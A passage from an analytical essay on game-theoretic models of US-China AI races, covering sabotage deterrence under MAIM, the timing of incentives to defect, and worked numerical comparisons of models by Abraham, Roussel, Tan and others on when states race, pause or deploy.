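Two publications from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, examine the conditions more closely. *Refining MAIM* identifies the main assumption as the existence of some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) add that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other groups but weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. They think projects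 are probably both highly visible and highly vulnerable while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. They list how long a state would need to reach a given capability as an open research question.

A third objection also concerns the time available. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no chance to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty. Whether they are right depends on how likely a rival is to detect the recursion in time. If the chance of detection were 15 percent a month, a six-month recursion would escape notice 38 percent of the time. If the rival also needed two months to decide on an attack and prepare it, the recursion would succeed 52 percent of the time.

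If a recursion proves too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would fall back on earlier lines with wider safety margins. An earlier line would leave more time but expose more research to sabotage, including work whose danger is disputed. If the line were drawn where AI assistance doubles the pace of research, Anthropic would already have crossed it, by its own account.

Peter Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Oscar Delaney question whether the threat of sabotage addresses a real danger, because they doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into a leap to superintelligence. It is still unknown whether the acceleration measured in 2026 will compound in this way.

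Even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose a leading state would gain 25 from success and lose only the 5 it had invested if rivals stopped it. If rivals had a 15 percent chance of detecting the project each month and sabotaged it immediately, the state would still gain on average by trying, even if the project took eleven months. If it would lose 60 from failure, it would gain only if the project took no more than about two months.

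Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that early, limited sabotage might steer it towards less dangerous methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know that it meant to continue and could consider stronger measures. But the more MAIM relies on those measures for deterrence, the more it risks the war it is supposed to prevent.

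### Before and after a crossing

Before a research threshold, the leader's temptation to cheat is strongest when little work remains, because it could break out quickly but could still lose the prize to sabotage or a failed inspection. The laggard's temptation to attack grows at about the same time, because power is about to shift rapidly and its expected payoff from war is still high. These temptations reinforce each other, since the laggard may strike earlier if it expects a secret dash, and the leader may dash sooner if it expects a strike.

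When the leader crosses a research threshold, the laggard does not immediately lose its motive to defect. If the laggard learns of the crossing months before it yields any weapon, the news acts like the early signal in the coin-toss example, which led the future loser to attack while it still could. If the threshold is itself a military ability, such as being able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, the laggard may not have those months.

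The rising state's temptation to use force peaks later than the declining state's. In the S-shaped example, suppose an agreement promises each state half of every year's 100, which is worth 1,250 to the rising state. War is worth 1,000 to it in year 5, so it would keep the agreement. In year 6 war is worth 1,360, so it prefers war for the first time. That preference grows each year, and by year 10 war is worth 1,760. The declining state wants to attack from year 3 but has lost interest by year 8. The rising state may not need to fight, because its rival would probably accept worse terms.

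If the laggard then begins to catch up, the leader's best time to attack is just before the laggard's fastest gains. If the leader's advantage depends on automated research, that may be when the laggard is about to automate its own research.

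## What models of AI races find when these quantities vary

Bargaining models of war centre on what a conflict would destroy. Most recent models of AI races add the risk that a developer in a hurry loses control of its AI and harms every country. In these models, two states or companies choose between speed and caution. Defection usually means speeding up while the other side holds back.

### The prize against the shared risk

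*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts with a simple case in which two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first. That state receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of K from accidents, misuse or conflict between great powers.

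A state that expects its rival to keep to the baseline gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a state's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which adds 16 to its expected payoff before costs. If the shared cost is 10, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. If both accelerate, each can expect 50, compared with 60 if both show restraint.

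If the shared cost is 20, neither state gains by breaking a mutual restraint agreement. But a state that expects its rival to accelerate still prefers to accelerate too, as it does under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs. Here, the reason is that both states will bear the cost of 20 anyway. Restraint and racing are both stable, so game theorists call this a coordination game.

The temptation to defect grows in proportion to the prize, A − B. It also grows if cutting corners does more to raise a state's chance of being first. If accelerating alone gave a state a 90 percent chance, the shared cost would have to exceed 32 to deter it. No state's chance can exceed 100 percent, so a shared cost of more than half the prize always makes mutual restraint stable.

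Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on these values. If they disagreed, a government that put the shared cost at 10 would break an agreement that looked stable to a rival that put it at 20. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint is rational only if both governments see the danger as large compared with the prize and each expects the other to hold back.

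### Repetition, speed and sudden weapons

In a second version, the two states choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If one accelerates, the other accelerates from the next round on, so the defector's head start lasts only one round. Both then race until the end.

If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, the head start is worth a tenth of 16, or 1.6. Ignoring what the states earn before AGI arrives, any shared cost above 1.6 is then enough to deter defection, compared with 16 when they choose only once. The threshold rises to 8 if the chance is 50 percent a round, and to 14.4 if it is 90 percent. A round is effectively the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond, so faster progress and slower inspections both weaken restraint by raising the chance that AGI arrives within a round.

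A distant AGI can also make restraint harder, because faster development may bring in more money before AGI arrives. Suppose each state must commit to one pace until then, and the shared cost is 20. When AGI arrives, restraint is worth 4 more than accelerating alone. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, accelerating is tempting only if it earns more than 4 extra per round in the meantime. If the chance is 10 percent, an extra 0.45 per round is enough.

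Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. The paper begins with a single game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable.

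Repetition helps sustain cooperation in the model of Abraham and colleagues because the victim of a breach can always retaliate. A decisive wonder weapon would bring back Fearon's gunslinger problem by removing that ability. Root's first result also requires each side to be able to sabotage the other without losing too much itself, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* casts doubt on whether they could.

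Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. An invented example shows why accumulation might matter. Suppose each act of sabotage gains a state 5 units of value but adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that destroys everything. If the state counts only this year's value of 100, the added risk is an expected loss of 1, so sabotage is still worthwhile. If it counts a future stream worth 2,500, the expected loss rises to 25, which exceeds the gain.

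### When one state is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state start ahead in a contest to build superintelligence, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat the two states as equals. Each state either races or pauses. Pausing slows a state down but makes its AI completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

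Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both states C, which can exceed 1 because extinction would be worse than defeat. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and σ a measure of how far luck can overcome a difference in capability. If its rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

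C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × (1 − P) − 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all contest (W = 1) with σ at 0.1, the right-hand side is about 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.6. Each state will keep to a mutual pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good (C ≥ 1.6). A state needs a much stronger reason to pause when its rival is racing, because pausing would then probably let the rival win. For evenly matched states, C has to reach 8.9.

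The formulas give these results for different gaps:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above | Between the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | Either outcome is stable |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 | Either outcome is stable |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

A leader with a large gap has little reason to gamble, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard will probably lose unless it cuts corners, so whether a mutual pause is possible depends on the laggard. In the last row, where C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard races.

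In Roussel and colleagues' model, the range of C over which racing is the only stable outcome is widest when the leader has a 79 percent chance of winning. It then extends to a C of about 3.1, roughly twice as far as when the two states are level. They describe racing as dominant when the states are neck and neck, and their formulas support this in one sense, because a mutual race can persist at higher values of C when the states are level than at any other gap.

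Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 makes restraint easier. For evenly matched states, it reduces the two limits from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed raises the chance of winning by less when luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they made a race less decisive.

Roussel and colleagues present σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one. A chance that superintelligence is impossible would reduce the expected prize and the expected danger by the same proportion, and would not change the choice between racing and pausing.

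A mutual pause in the model also still ends with one state winning, but safely. A laggard that agrees to pause in a winner-take-all contest therefore accepts that it will probably be dominated later. The model doesn't cover a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would give the laggard a quite different outcome.

It is unclear how high governments think C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the danger are rising, citing statements by leading researchers, the creation of national AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. This is better evidence about experts and the public than about leaders, and Trump's rejection of global AI rules in November 2026 is evidence against such a rise among leaders.

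In an earlier paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, even a laggard with almost no chance of winning may race. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.7 percent at the leader's pace and 2.9 percent if it races while the leader has paused. With C at 2, the gain from racing is worth less than 1 percent of the prize, so even a small penalty for racing, such as a fine or a lost trade deal, would make the laggard hold back.

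### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, models a later moment, when two states are already racing and each could deploy AGI. Deploying first costs I and succeeds with probability π, in which case the winner gets V and the state that waited gets nothing. If deployment fails, each state loses D in the resulting disaster, including the one that waited.

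A state would rather deploy first than let its rival do so if V exceeds I/π. The cost of a disaster, D, does not appear in this threshold because it is the same whichever state deploys. But the state expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 500. States deploy AGI if it is worth more than 12.5, but they expect a net loss from deploying unless it is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". At a value of 100, a state expects to lose 30 if it deploys and 100 if it waits for its rival to deploy. If a disaster were ten times as bad, it would expect to lose 930 by deploying and 1,000 by waiting, so deploying would still be better by 70. The region widens as the disaster gets worse, because the upper threshold rises while the lower one stays the same.

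Uncertainty about how AGI's value will develop does not affect either threshold. Speed matters because it leaves less time for safety research. If π fell to 0.5, states would deploy at a value of 20 but would break even only at 520.

A state may also believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it gives itself an 80 percent chance of success and its rival 70 percent, going first appears to lower the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. With D at 500, that adds 50 to the advantage of deploying first, and a worse disaster would add more. So a serious accident that persuaded both governments that AI was dangerous could speed up the race.

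One of Tan's two proposed remedies is to give the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be about 48 percent in the example. But the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming dominant, so this remedy has the original commitment problem.

The other is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AI without independent safety certification. Only the state that deploys can lose the deposit, so it affects the decision to deploy, unlike the cost of a disaster. If a state stood to lose 100 whenever its AI proved unsafe, the value at which it deployed would rise from 12.5 to 37.5. Complete protection would take a deposit of 1,000, twice the cost of a disaster to each state, and Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral on that scale against global ruin. If states were the ones paying deposits, someone would also have to hold the money and be able to keep it from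 a superpower.

### Why the same catastrophe deters in one model and not in another

Tan's model partly agrees with that of Abraham and colleagues, although their results look opposite. In both, a state whose rival is certain to race will face the disaster whatever it does, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. Abraham and colleagues also consider a state whose rival is holding back. Defecting would then create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist, and a large enough danger deters the state. Tan draws this distinction too, noting that Abraham and colleagues study states deciding whether to start a race. Shared danger can therefore help keep an agreement in place while doing little to stop a race that has already begun.

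The danger also matters again if waiting gains time. Suppose the rival in Tan's example would deploy a year later, and the extra year of safety research raised its chance of success from 80 to 85 percent. Deploying now is still worth 70 more than letting a rival deploy an equally unsafe system now, but waiting lowers the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points. Waiting is then better if the loss from a disaster would exceed 1,400. Safety does improve with time in Tan's formula, but the comparison uses the same deployment date for both choices.

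The models therefore differ mainly in how a state's restraint affects the risk while its rival races. In Tan's model and in Abraham and colleagues' model, it doesn't change the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it lowers the risk a little, because the careful state might still win. If two evenly matched states both race, the chance of disaster is 15 percent, and if one of them pauses, it falls only to about 12 percent. Because this reduction is so small, C has to reach 8.9 before a state pauses alone.

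Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while their research creates a common risk of disaster. Perpetual racing is sustainable when the risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. A firm's internal systems become visible, and start to produce profits and risk, only after a delay, so a rival may be late to see that the firm has sped up.

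The conclusions of a few models follow almost entirely from the payoffs they assume. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. Safety work slows capability down, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both states cut safety to the minimum. But this measure of security leaves out losses from a disaster. If each state has a capability of 10 when racing and 8 when pausing, and ψ is 1, each has a security of zero whether both race or both pause. If ψ is 0.5, each has a security of 5 when both race and 4 when both pause. The model shows what states do if they care only about relative and absolute power, so it can't show whether fear of disaster would change their minds.

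Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the incentive to race into three parts that other models often combine: discounting, the harm that a developer's risks do to others, and the contest itself. This matters for restraint agreements because each part needs a different remedy. For example, sharing the prize reduces the gain from beating a rival, but it doesn't change a government's desire to have the benefits sooner.

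The three models with explicit thresholds compare as follows:

| What rises | Abraham and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of winning | Racing is more tempting | Racing is more tempting | States deploy earlier |
| Speed | Racing is more tempting if rivals have less time to retaliate | Not modelled separately | Less safety research, so expected losses are larger |
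| Gap between the states | Not modelled | The leader is less tempted, the laggard more | Not modelled |
| Uncertainty | Not modelled | More luck makes racing less tempting | No effect from uncertainty about AGI's value |
| Cost of a shared disaster | Less tempting if the rival holds back, no effect if it races | Racing is less tempting | No effect, unless a state thinks its AI is safer than its rival's |

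The most robust result, found in all three models, is that the incentive to defect grows with the size of the prize, meaning the difference between winning and losing. This is close to an assumption, since each model lets a state improve its chance of winning by hurrying. A bigger prize could instead be a reason for caution if haste caused accidents and a public backlash that delayed the project, as Abraham and colleagues say it might, or if the second developer could copy the first cheaply and do better.

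A state is also more likely to race when it expects its rival to, and this result holds widely. It would weaken if two racing states created much more danger than one. In the first example, suppose the shared cost were 30 if one state accelerated and 50 if both did. A state facing a racing rival would gain 16 by accelerating too but add 20 to its own costs, so it would hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this added danger as a possible extension of their model.

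### What the models hold fixed

In most of these models, the value of winning is an assumed number, but in bargaining theory it depends on what the winner can take and what the loser can still refuse. In the coin-toss example, the winner ends up with between 72 and 92 out of 100 and the loser gets the rest, so winning is worth between 44 and 84 more than losing. If one side can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent by accelerating while the other doesn't, the shared loss needed to deter it is between about 9 and 17.

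If a conflict would be so destructive that an equal split would survive the power shift, winning the race would be worth no more than losing it, and there would be no prize to race for. Fearon and those who expect the winner to take all therefore also disagree about how much more winning is worth than losing, which is the most important number in the race models.

The models also largely leave out how power changes during an agreement. Roussel and colleagues keep the gap constant, so a leader that pauses stays ahead. If a pause instead let the laggard catch up before the contest resumed, a leader's 88 percent chance of winning would fall to 50 percent. In the original model, this leader would join a mutual pause however little it feared losing control, but with catch-up it would join only if C were above about 2.2.

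Side payments could help where the leader wants to pause but the laggard doesn't. In that case, with C at 2, a mutual pause is worth 0.88 to the leader and 0.12 to the laggard. If the laggard races, the leader gets about 0.51 and the laggard 0.21. Both would therefore gain if the leader gave the laggard anything between 0.09 and 0.37 to join the pause. The leader would have to provide this while the laggard could still race, since a promise to share the eventual prize would be hard to believe. It could offer chips or access to its models, for instance, but these would also make the laggard stronger.

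Renegotiation can undermine the threat that sustains restraint in the repeated game. Suppose the shared cost is 10 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round. Restraint is worth 60 to each state. Accelerating for one round and then facing a permanent race is worth only 51.6, so each state keeps to the agreement. After a breach, however, both states would rather restore restraint, worth 60, than continue racing, worth 50. If a state expects to be forgiven after one round, defecting is worth 60.6, so it defects. A penalty of about 0.7 in the new agreement would be enough to remove this incentive, but if the breach had widened the defector's lead, the defector might be strong enough to refuse the penalty.
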